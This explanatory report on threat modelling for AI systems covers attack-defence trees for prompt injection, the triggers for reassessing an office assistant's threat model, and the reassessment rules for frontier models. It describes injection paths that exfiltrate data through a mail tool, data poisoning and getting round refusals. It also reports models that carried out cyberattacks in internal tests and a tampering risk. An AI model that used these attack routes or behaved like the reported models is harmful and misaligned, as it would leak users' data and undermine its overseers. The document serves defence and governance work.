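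The team keeps a separate list of attacks and the capabilities each one requires. One of the paper's examples is a backdoor in a filter that blocks offensive adverts. The attacker must be able to contribute images with a hidden pattern to the training data, so that the filter learns to pass anything with that pattern, and later to add the pattern to an offensive advert. If the analysis shows that an attacker could do both, the backdoor is a threat to that product. When someone publishes a new attack, the team adds its requirements to the list and compares them with its existing analysis.

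This approach also covers models bought from a supplier, which the three methods in the July comparison did not. The report writer's developers cannot inspect how the supplier trained its model, but they can record what they assume an attacker might have done to the training data and give a reason, such as the supplier's reputation or documents about the data's origin. They should not assume too readily that the data is safe, because Shostack cites research in which about 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes.

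Specialists can also contribute without knowing much about AI. A hardware engineer who finds that a fault could briefly change the model's parameters only has to record this, and the list of attacks shows what it makes possible. The method requires a lot of preparation, since someone has to assess every asset at every stage and keep the list of attacks up to date. It also shows only that an attack is possible. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues work through two systems themselves, but do not report whether other teams find more threats this way or spend less time. They see their approach as a complement to ATLAS, whose entries could include the required capabilities.

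STRIDE with a short list of AI threats seems the sensible start for a company that only calls a model, provided somebody on the team knows what the attacks look like. Asset-centred analysis is easier to justify for a company that trains models or assembles its own datasets, because it has more assets to protect and can reuse the work. Both judgements are based on how the methods work, since nobody has run them side by side.

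### Combining threats in an attack-defence tree

All these methods produce lists of threats, but a real attacker may need to carry out several in sequence. An attack-defence tree is an attack tree that also shows defences, each attached to the steps it hinders. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) built such trees for a hypothetical healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, using their records and outside tools. The roots are three possible goals of an attacker: interfering with treatment, obtaining health records and cutting off access to them.

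Each path has two stages. The attacker first gains a foothold and then exploits it. To score a step, Nagaraja and Bahsi find a published vulnerability that resembles it and take its exploitability from the CVSS formula, which car makers can also use for feasibility. Higher means easier, and the maximum is 3.89. The scores then move up the tree:

- Where any one branch is enough, the score is the highest among them, because the attacker will choose the easiest.
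- Where the attacker needs every branch, or two stages in order, the score is the lowest, because the hardest step decides.
- If most of the possible footholds are complex to achieve, the second stage counts as complex too, which lowers its score. A tie counts as complex.

For prompt injection aimed at a patient's treatment, the tree has five footholds.

| Foothold | Score |
|---|---|
| Taking over a user's account | 2.84 |
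| Taking over a user's computer | 3.89 |
| Being a malicious user | 2.84 |
| Stealing an access key | 2.07 |
| Intercepting the web session | 2.22 |

The highest exploitability score is 3.89. Only the last foothold is complex, so injecting the prompt also keeps its score of 3.89, and so does the path. Harm is counted once, at the root. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the damage to the integrity of treatment as high, which scores 3.60 under the CVSS formula. Adding this to the path's score and rounding up gives 7.5 out of 10.

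Defences change the scores of individual steps, and the team recalculates the path. Costs run from 1 (very low) to 4 (high).

| Defences | Foothold | Injection | Path | Severity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | |
| Tie sessions to known devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five footholds | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean up inputs and separate them from instructions | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
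| Harden all five and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

This is more informative than a list. Protecting one foothold achieves little because the attacker uses another. Cleaning up inputs gets most of the benefit and may cost less. Human approval does not improve the score once the footholds are hardened, although Nagaraja and Bahsi would still consider it as a last safeguard for decisions with serious consequences.

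The absolute scores are much less informative, since 13 of the 15 attack branches they scored came out at exactly 7.5. They attribute this to the coarse steps of CVSS and to their choice of serious attacks that anyone on the network can attempt. They advise looking at how much a defence changes a score. Taking the lowest score in a sequence also makes a long attack look no harder than its hardest step. Schneier's attack trees add up the costs of all the required steps, which better suits attacks that combine several steps.

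The third rule is the most doubtful. Suppose a team reuses this tree for the report writer. It has to add a sixth foothold, sending the company an email, which scores 3.89 because anyone can do it. The company then hardens the other five, after which three of the six footholds are complex and three are not. The rule counts a tie as complex, so the injection score falls to 2.22 and the severity drops from 7.5 to 5.9, even though a stranger can email a poisoned PDF as easily as before. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the tie rule conservative, but here it understates the risk. A team can avoid the problem by scoring the email route as a separate path, where the severity stays at 7.5 until the company defends against poisoned PDFs.

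## Which events reopen the threat model of an office assistant

A threat model describes a system at one moment, and later events can make parts of it wrong. A reassessment trigger is an event or date that requires someone to reopen the model. The company with the office assistant will not answer all 44 of its questions again after every event, so it needs to know which answers each event affects. The five events below are separate cases, each starting from the original assistant.

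The threat model's main entry concerns an outsider whose email makes the assistant leak a confidential document. The entry relies on three safeguards: keeping confidential documents out of answers that draw on outside mail, stripping outside addresses, and logging. It also assumes that confidential documents are labelled correctly and that no text carries over between answers.

### The assistant gains a tool that sends mail

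Employees are tired of copying the assistant's drafts into their mail program, so the developers add a tool that sends a message when the model requests one. The diagram gains a process (the mail tool), an outside party (the recipient) and two flows, one from the assistant service to the tool and one from the tool to the recipient. By the STRIDE chart, that makes

6 + 2 + 2 × 3 = 14

new questions, for a total of 58.

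The new questions cover the tool itself, such as whether someone could flood it with requests or later deny having sent a message, but not its effect on the older parts. Before the change, information could leave the company only through an employee. Now untrusted mail can lead directly to an outgoing message. The service retrieves the sender's text, the model follows the instructions in it, and the tool sends the result to an address the sender chose. The sender can read what comes back and use it to improve the next attempt.

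An earlier answer should be reviewed if it relied on an employee acting as an intermediary between the model and the outside world. Under this rule, 12 of the 44 questions need to be reopened.

| Kind of threat | Where the team looks again | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Outside sender, since the assistant may now reply to a forged customer | 1 |
| Tampering | Mail and documents, assistant service, language model, and the four flows that carry text from the sender to the model and back to the service | 7 |
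| Information disclosure | Mail and documents, assistant service | 2 |
| Elevation of privilege | Assistant service, language model | 2 |

The team answers 26 of the 58 questions and can keep its earlier answers to the other 32, though another team might divide them differently. For instance, a stranger who signs in as an employee can now send mail in that employee's name. This makes the threat more serious, but the ways of getting in are the same, so the team only has to change the threat's rating.

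The recorded decisions hold up less well than the answers. Of the two assumptions, only the one about labels survives unchanged.

| Part of the entry | After the mail tool |
|---|---|
| Leave out confidential documents when the text includes outside mail | Still useful, but the rule must cover a whole task, because one task may now take several steps |
| Strip outside addresses from answers | Does not cover the tool, which needs an outside address to work |
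| Log the model's input and output | Must also record each message and the request behind it |
| Assume that no text carries over between answers | Probably false, since the assistant may read a mail, look up a document and then write a message |
| Accept leaks through pasting | Needs a new decision, because a leak no longer requires an employee to do anything |
| Accept false answers | Needs a new decision, because a false statement can reach a customer in the company's name |

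A team that answered only the 14 new questions could therefore finish the threat model and still have its main entry wrong. One remedy is to require an employee to approve every message to an outsider, with the address and full text displayed. That restores the missing step, although someone who approves forty messages a day may soon stop reading them.

### The supplier replaces the model

When the supplier retires the hosted model and offers a successor, the diagram and the 44 questions stay the same. The team has to reassess its beliefs about the language model process and the two flows that connect it to the assistant service.

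After a change of model, most of the safeguards can stand because they are in ordinary program code. Even a model that is easier to manipulate cannot leak a document that the service never sent it. The filter for outside addresses is less certain because the developers probably tested it on the old model's answers. The new model may write an address in a form that the filter misses but the employee's screen still turns into a link. The supplier may also have changed how long it keeps customers' text, or added a memory feature, which would break the assumption that no text carries over. The risk of false answers needs to be measured again because it was accepted on the basis of the old model's error rate.

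The team can send the old and new models the same set of hostile emails, first without the safeguards, to see how often each model obeys, and then with them, to see whether anything gets out. A small test will often miss a real change. Suppose the old model obeys 2% of such emails and the new one 5.5%. If the team sends 100 emails and flags a change when the new model obeys at least five, it will detect the difference only about 65% of the time. With 500 emails and a threshold of 16, it will detect the difference about 99% of the time. If the new model's rate were still 2%, each test would give a false alarm about one time in twenty.

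All of this depends on knowing that the model has changed. If the supplier lets customers stay on a chosen version, the company can decide when to switch and test the new version first. Otherwise, the service should log whatever version identifier comes with each reply and alert a developer when it changes.

### A similar product leaks data

The company wrote its main entry with EchoLeak in mind, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft had fixed by June 2025. Microsoft's fix protected only Copilot, so a company that had finished its own threat model that spring would have had to decide whether a flaw in another company's product was its concern.

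The team can begin without the technical details. The EchoLeak attack started with incoming mail, passed through the text that the assistant retrieved, and ended with data leaving the company without anyone clicking anything. The team can compare each of these steps with the leaves of its attack tree. The last step most closely matches the leaf where the employee's screen contacts an outside address by itself. If the team had marked that leaf impossible or left it out, the goal at the root may now be reachable.

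The flows to re-examine are the incoming mail, the retrieved text, the model's input and output, and the answer. Any decision to accept the risk because nobody had carried out such an attack also has to be withdrawn. The answers about signing in, the log and what the supplier's staff can read can stay as they are, because the report doesn't affect them.

A later report of the same kind may need much less work. *ReLeak*, from December 2026, describes three more ways to get data out of Copilot. A team that already removes outside addresses and separates outside mail from confidential documents can check whether either safeguard would block each of the three, test any doubtful case, and record the result. The team has to reopen the tree only if a report contains a step that the tree lacks or wrongly rules out. This threshold matters because reports about AI assistants now arrive often, and most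 will describe a route the team already knows.

### Weaknesses appear in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each company, during tests of models it had not yet released, had discovered mathematical flaws in cryptographic methods on which internet traffic depends. These flaws are as old as the methods themselves. The announcement changes the evidence for the company's unwritten assumption that nobody can read or alter data in transit, even though the assistant itself has not changed.

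The two companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies had already said on 2 December that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery is new, valid and about algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needs a quantum computer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) followed on 3 December with a statement that refers only to "quantum-vulnerable" standards, as the security researcher Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

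The owner can still identify the 14 answers that need another look. Ten concern tampering and disclosure, because five of the assistant's seven flows cross the trust boundary and each relies on encryption against both threats. The other four concern spoofing, because cryptography also helps to prove the identity of the two outside parties and the two processes. The entry on hostile mail can stand, because an attacker can send such mail without breaking any encryption.

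| Flows | Who can change the encryption | What the company can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer, between employee and assistant service | The company, with the makers of its browsers | Update the service's settings and keep automatic updates on |
| Incoming mail | The mail provider and each sender's provider | Ask the mail provider for its plans |
| Text sent to the model, and its reply | The supplier and the company | Ask the supplier for a migration date and record it |

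The first step is to list the cryptography used on each data flow. NIST's *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) identifies the older standards that a quantum computer could break and the post-quantum standards that should replace them, so the company can sort its inventory by that list. The December findings do not affect the post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) summarises the NSA's advice to operators of sensitive government networks, which also includes moving web services to version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections, and dealing with equipment that nobody can update. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the guidance treats longer keys for the older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a possible temporary measure where an upgrade has to wait.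 If the assistant's supplier is Anthropic or OpenAI, the company can already record a date, because both intend to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027.

An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a method exists. If the documents must stay secret for five years and the migration takes one, traffic recorded on the last day before the switch must resist decryption for another five years, so the company depends on the old cryptography for six. Few people can tell whether it will last that long, but the company can first migrate the flows with the longest combined migration time and secrecy period.

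The threat model makes a separate assumption about whether anyone is recording this company's traffic. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data. Earlier in the year, Shostack + Associates' *Secure By Design roundup* (2026) argued that most organisations have no adversaries who would do this. The December findings affect estimates of when such data could become readable, but do little to change who would want it. Whitehouse expects exploitation to remain a national security matter and does not expect criminals to manage it. A furniture maker could reasonably keep assuming that nobody is recording its traffic and set a date to review that assumption, but a defence supplier should not keep it.

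The company could also do too much. Soghoian reports several outside guesses, including cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda's inference that the hidden discovery may be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Such a guess could help the company decide which part of its inventory to examine first, but it is a poor reason to replace algorithms overnight. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) makes the same case from the NSA's list of steps. Some steps have to follow others; for example, a new certificate authority must be set up before it can issue certificates. An order to begin immediately is also different from an order to finish immediately. Britain has kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems.

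Other cryptographic news from 2026 shows where to set the threshold for reopening the threat model. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither affected any production system, so a note in the company's records would have been enough. On 30 November, Anthropic published work that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards but does not break them in practice. An owner who confused this with the December announcement, which concerns different algorithms, might conclude that the replacements were broken and put off the migration. The sensible response to the November work is to record confidence in the new standards as an assumption too, and to make sure that the company could replace them.

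### A year passes with no recorded change

The fifth event is the passing of a year since the last review with nothing entered in the change log. An empty log is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because many changes are never logged. Over a year the document store grows, people change jobs but keep their access, and a developer may connect a new mailbox for a trial and forget it. The employee who was supposed to read security reports may have left.

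The team therefore starts with the assumptions and the diagram and leaves the 44 answers for later. An engineer uses the assistant service's settings and network records to list the connections it actually makes, then compares them with the arrows in the diagram. An eighth connection would reopen the model, as the mail tool did.

Someone needs to check the labels by hand. Suppose they draw 200 documents at random from the folders that should be confidential and find that every one is labelled correctly. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 1.5% of the documents in those folders are wrongly labelled. In a store of 10,000 such documents, nearly 150 could still have the wrong label, and the assistant would treat them as harmless. The team accepted a risk from unlabelled documents, and it can now decide whether it would accept 150 of them.

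If every check passes, the answers stand for another year and the team records the date, what it checked and why it changed nothing.

### A trigger register

These events suggest building the list of triggers from the threat model's assumptions and decisions, since a list of imaginable events could never be complete. For each assumption, the team writes down what would show it to be false, who would notice, and which part of the analysis depends on it.

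| Assumption | Evidence that would break it | Who watches | What the team redoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can only answer the employee who asked | A proposed change adds a tool, a store or a connection | Lead developer, before approving the change | Questions for the new parts, and for every old part on a route from outside text to them |
| The model obeys hostile text no more often than in the last test | A new version identifier in the log, or a notice from the supplier | Automatic alert to the lead developer | The hostile-email test, the address filter, memory and storage settings |
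| The safeguards cover every way out of the company | A report on a similar product with a step that the attack tree lacks or rules out | Security analyst | The affected branch, and any risk accepted because of it |
| Nobody can read or alter connections while their content is secret | Officials confirm a weakness in algorithms in use, or a supplier misses its migration date | Head of infrastructure | The cryptographic inventory and the 14 questions that depend on it |
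| Confidential documents carry the right label | Someone finds a wrong label, in the yearly sample or by chance | Records manager | The decision to rely on labels |
| The diagram matches the running system | Twelve months since the last comparison | Product owner | The comparison, then a check of every other row |

The person who watches an assumption often cannot make it true. The supplier, for example, controls how the model behaves but has no reason to tell the company that one of the company's assumptions has failed. If a row has no name in the third column, its trigger will probably never reopen the threat model.

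The register also has to list the system's dependencies. The word "encryption" was not in the original entry, so anyone who searched the threat model for it in December would have found no reason to reopen the model.

### Shostack's GPS advisory

An outside expert can sometimes do part of the watching for such events. In January 2026, *Threat Advisory* (Shostack, 2026) told organisations to update any threat model that relies on GPS, the satellite system that supplies location and time. Attacks on GPS were already known, but analysts had often dismissed them as unlikely outside a war. The advisory argues that this judgement no longer holds. Its evidence includes a report by OPSGroup, an aviation organisation, that the average number of flights receiving false GPS signals had risen from 300 a day in early 2024 to 1,500. The advisory repeats OPSGroup's figure of a 500% increase, but the correct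 figure is 400%. Voluntary reports from flight crews to NASA also suggest an increase.

To follow the procedure, a team searches its old threat models for "GPS", "navigation" and "location", then fills in a grid of nine cells, in which location and time are each unaffected, jammed or false. The team records the worst outcome in each cell before considering how likely it is. Shostack expects this to take an hour or less for a product that hardly uses GPS and up to a few hours for each affected line of business. Deciding on a response can take much longer. Even a team that changes nothing should keep a record, as evidence of diligence if something later goes wrong.

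The search would find nothing for the office assistant. That is nearly the right result, but data centres often set their clocks by GPS, and a wrong clock could make the log useless as evidence or make valid certificates appear to have expired. The advisory discusses time at some length, but its search terms don't include "time" or "clock". The team would have found the dependence by asking the people who run the data centre.

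Shostack also says to update a threat model when the threat landscape changes, which he calls rare, when the technology changes substantially, and at least once a year. *GPS Advisory/The changing threat landscape*, a forum post about the advisory, recommends a regular review every three to twelve months, depending on how much the product is changing. Each of the assistant's five events fits one of these occasions. Changes in the threat landscape seem rare for GPS but more frequent for assistants built on language models, because researchers are still finding out which attacks work on them.

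### What official guidance counts as a significant change

Official guidance is clearest about changes an organisation makes itself. NIST's Special Publication 800-37 (2018), which sets out a risk management process for US federal agencies, defines a significant change as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. Its examples include new or upgraded software, changes in how a system processes information, and changes to cryptography. The mail tool clearly qualifies. The replaced model probably does too, although the supplier makes that change and the company may hear of it late.

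The examples cover outside events less well. One is credible information that an attacker is targeting the organisation, but EchoLeak was a flaw in another company's product and involved no such targeting. The news that makes it necessary to replace the assistant's cryptography would not directly match an example, though the replacement itself would. NIST's catalogue of security controls partly fills this gap by requiring a new risk assessment when other conditions affect security, but it leaves the organisation to decide what those conditions are.

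FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, introduced rules in 2025 on when providers must give notice of changes. Routine recurring changes need no special notice, "adaptive" changes need notice afterwards, and "transformative" changes need notice in advance. A provider could reasonably put a new model version in any of these categories. Customers can use the notices as evidence for the second row of the register, but only for changes that the provider considers worth reporting.

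The OWASP Foundation's general advice is to update a threat model after a new feature, a security incident, or a change in architecture or infrastructure. That covers the mail tool and, if "incident" is read broadly, EchoLeak. It does not obviously cover the cryptographic findings or the uneventful year. None of these lists is wrong, but a company that copied one as its own register would be best covered for the events it was least likely to overlook.

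### Too many triggers and too few

Suppose that in one year there are 12 model updates, 24 relevant reports of flaws, six new features and one annual review. If each of these 43 triggers reopened all 44 questions, at the five minutes per threat that the truck maker's teams needed, the meetings would take nearly 160 hours. With the register, a model update might take an hour and a report 15 minutes, while a new feature might reopen 26 questions, as the mail tool did. Including the full annual review, the total would be about 35 hours. These numbers are invented, but there would still be a gap if they changed by a fairly large amount.

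Besides taking hours, repeated full reviews encourage box-ticking, as the Dutch specialists feared. A team facing its fortieth full review has a strong incentive to copy its answers from the thirty-ninth, and the records would then contain many reviews that nobody had really carried out.

Having too few triggers can do more damage than having too many, because an outdated threat model is misleading. After the assistant gets a mail tool, the threat model still contains the old entry saying that the service strips outside addresses from every answer. That is still true, but a manager reading it would reasonably, and wrongly, conclude that the assistant cannot email a document to a stranger.

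It therefore makes sense to check new reports often, since ruling out an irrelevant one takes only about a quarter of an hour, but to reopen answers in the threat model only when an assumption in the register has failed.

Partial reviews can miss risks that arise when small changes combine. Suppose a new model version remembers earlier conversations, and the team decides this is harmless because the assistant can only answer the employee who asked. Three months later, another team adds the mail tool and checks it against a diagram that does not show the memory. Each review looks sound, but a hostile email from March could now influence a message sent in June. The annual comparison might catch this. A precaution that takes less work is for each review to record which other assumptions it relied on, so that adding the mail tool would reopen the decision about memory on the same day.

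## When developers must reassess frontier AI models

Like the company with the office assistant, the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models) has to ask how someone could attack its system, but it must also ask how someone could use the model to cause harm. For frontier models, a "threat model" usually means a path from something the model can do to harm on a very large scale.

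Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain how Google DeepMind uses such paths. Analysts ask who might misuse a model, which of its abilities that person would need, what they would do with them and how much damage would follow. The most plausible paths tell the developer which abilities to test for. Suppose one path is an attack on a power grid by criminals with little technical skill:

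1. The criminals get access to a model and find a way round its refusals.
2. The model finds a flaw in the grid operator's software.
3. The model writes a program that exploits the flaw.
4. The criminals run the program, and the operator does not notice in time.
5. A region loses power for several days.

Without the model, these criminals could not find the flaw or write the program. The developer therefore sets a capability threshold for those two steps, meaning the level of ability at which a model needs safeguards. The developer builds harmless test tasks that require the same skills, decides which score counts as reaching the threshold, and forecasts when a model will reach it, to allow time to prepare. The safeguards might include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, limiting access to vetted users and protecting the model from theft.

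Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds. A model reaches one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The thresholds also need revision. Anthropic revised two of the four between April and July 2026, one of them twice. It admits that the threshold for automated AI research has been hard to define in measurable terms.

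According to Shah and colleagues, developers can argue that a model is safe enough to release if tests show that it lacks the dangerous ability or, if it has the ability, that determined testers cannot get past the safeguards. More training or a new tool can undermine the first argument, and a newly discovered way round the model's refusals can undermine the second even if the model itself has not changed. A good set of reassessment triggers has to cover both kinds of change.

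### What obliges an update in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those that could harm society on a large scale. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

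A signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must justify the claim that the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This list is similar to the trigger register for the office assistant.

The signatory must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples:

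- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's abilities or tendencies have changed, or will change, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
- People use the model differently, or companies have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New findings suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, for instance because test methods have improved.

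A signatory that deliberately changes a model must finish the full reassessment and the updated report before offering the new version on the market. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for reassessment, which is as loose as the wording in UN Regulation No. 155 for cars. The AI Office must receive the update within five business days of the signatory approving it internally, so a slow internal review breaks no fixed deadline. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it has an interim report and believes the signatory is acting in good faith.

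Signatories must also send an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They can skip it if the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model for every identified risk. The first exception weakens the requirement considerably, because when no report arrives, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer checked the model for changes.

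Incident reports have much tighter deadlines. A signatory must send its first report within two days if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. These deadlines apply only to the reports, and the reassessment that follows still has only the "reasonable" limit.

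### High-risk systems in Europe and large developers in California

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider had not planned for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This rule may never apply to a frontier developer itself, but it could apply to a customer who builds a recruitment product on the developer's model if the developer replaces that model.

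This trigger is not yet in force for most such systems. It was postponed to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in general and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, addresses catastrophic risk, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. When they release a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. Each developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so the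 same change could require a report from one company but not from another.

The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. The developer sends the state a summary of its assessments of the risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

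### From multiples of computing power to judgement

The companies' first frameworks relied on a number. OpenAI's, from 2023, called for new tests whenever "effective compute" had doubled. Anthropic used a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind, in 2024, a sixfold one. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, so three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient make a ninefold increase. If effective compute grew ninefold in a year, a doubling would take

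12 × ln 2 / ln 9 ≈ 3.8 months,

while a fourfold increase would take 7.6 months and a sixfold one 9.8.

The three companies chose different intervals for much the same purpose. Measuring the interval in compute also misses improvements that come from giving an existing model new tools. Anthropic and Google DeepMind partly addressed this by also counting months of improvement after the main training. Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six in October 2024 because its teams were putting their effort into frequent tests rather than thorough ones.

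Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, from July, was still the current version on its policy page in early December. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, the company must publish an analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (acting against its developer's intentions) or from automated research.

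The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk, listed version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as current in November 2025. OpenAI's version 2 replaced the doubling with a description of the deployments that need assessment. These include new frontier models, updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability, and changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 calls for a further assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

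Compute still has two smaller roles. SB 53 uses it to define which models the law covers, and the Code allows it as a trigger, along with time, development stages and changes in who has access, for lighter tests during development.

The table sorts the main triggers by type.

| Type | Rule | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model | EU Code | Abilities or tendencies "have changed or will change materially" | Before release, if the change is deliberate |
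| Change in the model | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Substantial modification" | New conformity assessment; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Change in the model | SB 53 | New or "substantially modified" model | At or before release |
| Change in the model | Anthropic | Release of a "significantly more capable" model | On release |
| Change in the model | Anthropic | Internal model with significantly greater risks | 30 days after the company determines this |
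| Change in the model | OpenAI, version 2 | New frontier model, or an update with unexpectedly large gains | Before deployment |
| Change in the model | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | No set number of days |
| Tools or use | EU Code | New tools, more computing power per answer, new uses or integrations | Before release, if the developer changes the model; otherwise "reasonable" |
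| Tools or use | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Unplanned change of intended purpose | As above |
| Tools or use | OpenAI, version 2 | Significant change in the conditions of deployment | Before the change |
| Evidence or incident | EU Code | Serious incident, near miss, or findings that undermine the assessment | "Reasonable"; 2 to 15 days for the incident report |
| Evidence or incident | SB 53 | Critical safety incident (report only) | 15 days, or 24 hours |
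| Date | EU Code | Updated report on the most capable models; review of the company's framework | Six months, with exceptions; 12 months |
| Date | SB 53 | Review of the framework; summary of risk from internal use | One year; three months or another schedule |
| Date | Anthropic | Risk report | Three to six months |

Most of the reassessment triggers that concern changes to the model depend on a word such as "significantly", "substantially" or "materially", and the developer first decides whether the word applies. A fourfold increase in compute was a crude measure, but it was harder to dispute.

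Tools and uses probably get less attention than they should. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations have largely focused on a model's standard public release. They less consistently cover other settings that can materially change the model's biological risk, such as trusted-access programmes, which let selected users do more with it.

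### Two corrections in one scheduled report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes specific pathways to harm and then argues from numbered claims. The part on misaligned models in high-stakes settings makes eight claims, including that the threat modelling is sufficient. If new evidence undermines a claim, readers can see which part of the argument depended on it.

The report corrected two of Anthropic's earlier judgements. It raised its estimate of the risk that AI models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" (SC Media, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, 2026). Anthropic cited recent incidents, including one disclosed in June in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters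 off*, reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for the contractors' chats for 11 months. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result.

Anthropic's two triggers for an analysis between reports both require a more capable or riskier model, so neither correction meets them. Under its policy, Anthropic can leave an incident or a missing safeguard until the next scheduled report. Under the Code, by contrast, an incident is an express ground for an update, and a missing filter would undermine almost any justification that relied on it. The AI Office may therefore have learned of these problems before the public did, since it receives Model Reports almost without redactions, while the public gets summaries at most.

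The missing filters were especially hard to catch with event-based triggers, because the model had not changed and nobody had invented a new attack. Someone had to compare the safeguards on paper with those in operation, as the office assistant's team does when it checks its diagram against the system once a year.

### Tracking each assumption

Jackson and colleagues published their paper in September 2026, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Its subject is the risk model, which takes a path to harm and estimates how likely each step is and how much damage would follow. The paper proposes recording each assumption in such a model with its evidence and the analysts' confidence in it, so that when news arrives the maintainers can see what it affects. For the power grid, the record might begin like this:

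| Assumption | Value | Evidence | Confidence | News that would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year by groups of this kind | 40 | Threat intelligence | Medium | A new attack campaign |
| Share that get past the model's safeguards | 5% | Outside testers' results | Medium | A new way round the refusals, or a filter that is off |
| Share of those for which the model produces a working attack | 50% | Tests on practice networks | High, for this version | A new version, tool or test result |
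| Share of those that the operator fails to stop | 20% | Past incidents | Low | A change in operators' defences |

The numbers are invented. Multiplied together, they give

40 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2

successful attacks a year, or one every five years. If the safeguards stopped working altogether, the figure would rise twentyfold, to four a year. If the model produced a working attack every time, it would only double. The developer should therefore watch the safeguards more closely than the test scores, even though it may find the scores more interesting. The paper recommends this sort of sensitivity analysis as a partial check on a model's quality, and it seems just as useful for deciding which assumptions to monitor.

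Multiplying also treats the assumptions as independent, which they probably aren't. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that is good at writing malware is likely to also be good at evading detection. A new version could therefore raise the last two shares together, and a team that reassessed only the row about working attacks would underestimate the change.

Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally agreed that substantive changes in the evidence should prompt updates and that a fixed schedule alone is not enough. Their examples of such changes were a significantly more capable model, a new kind of attack campaign, the results of a new evaluation, and the failure of a core assumption. Analysts who rely only on a fixed schedule may update too rarely when things change quickly and repeat work unnecessarily when things change slowly.

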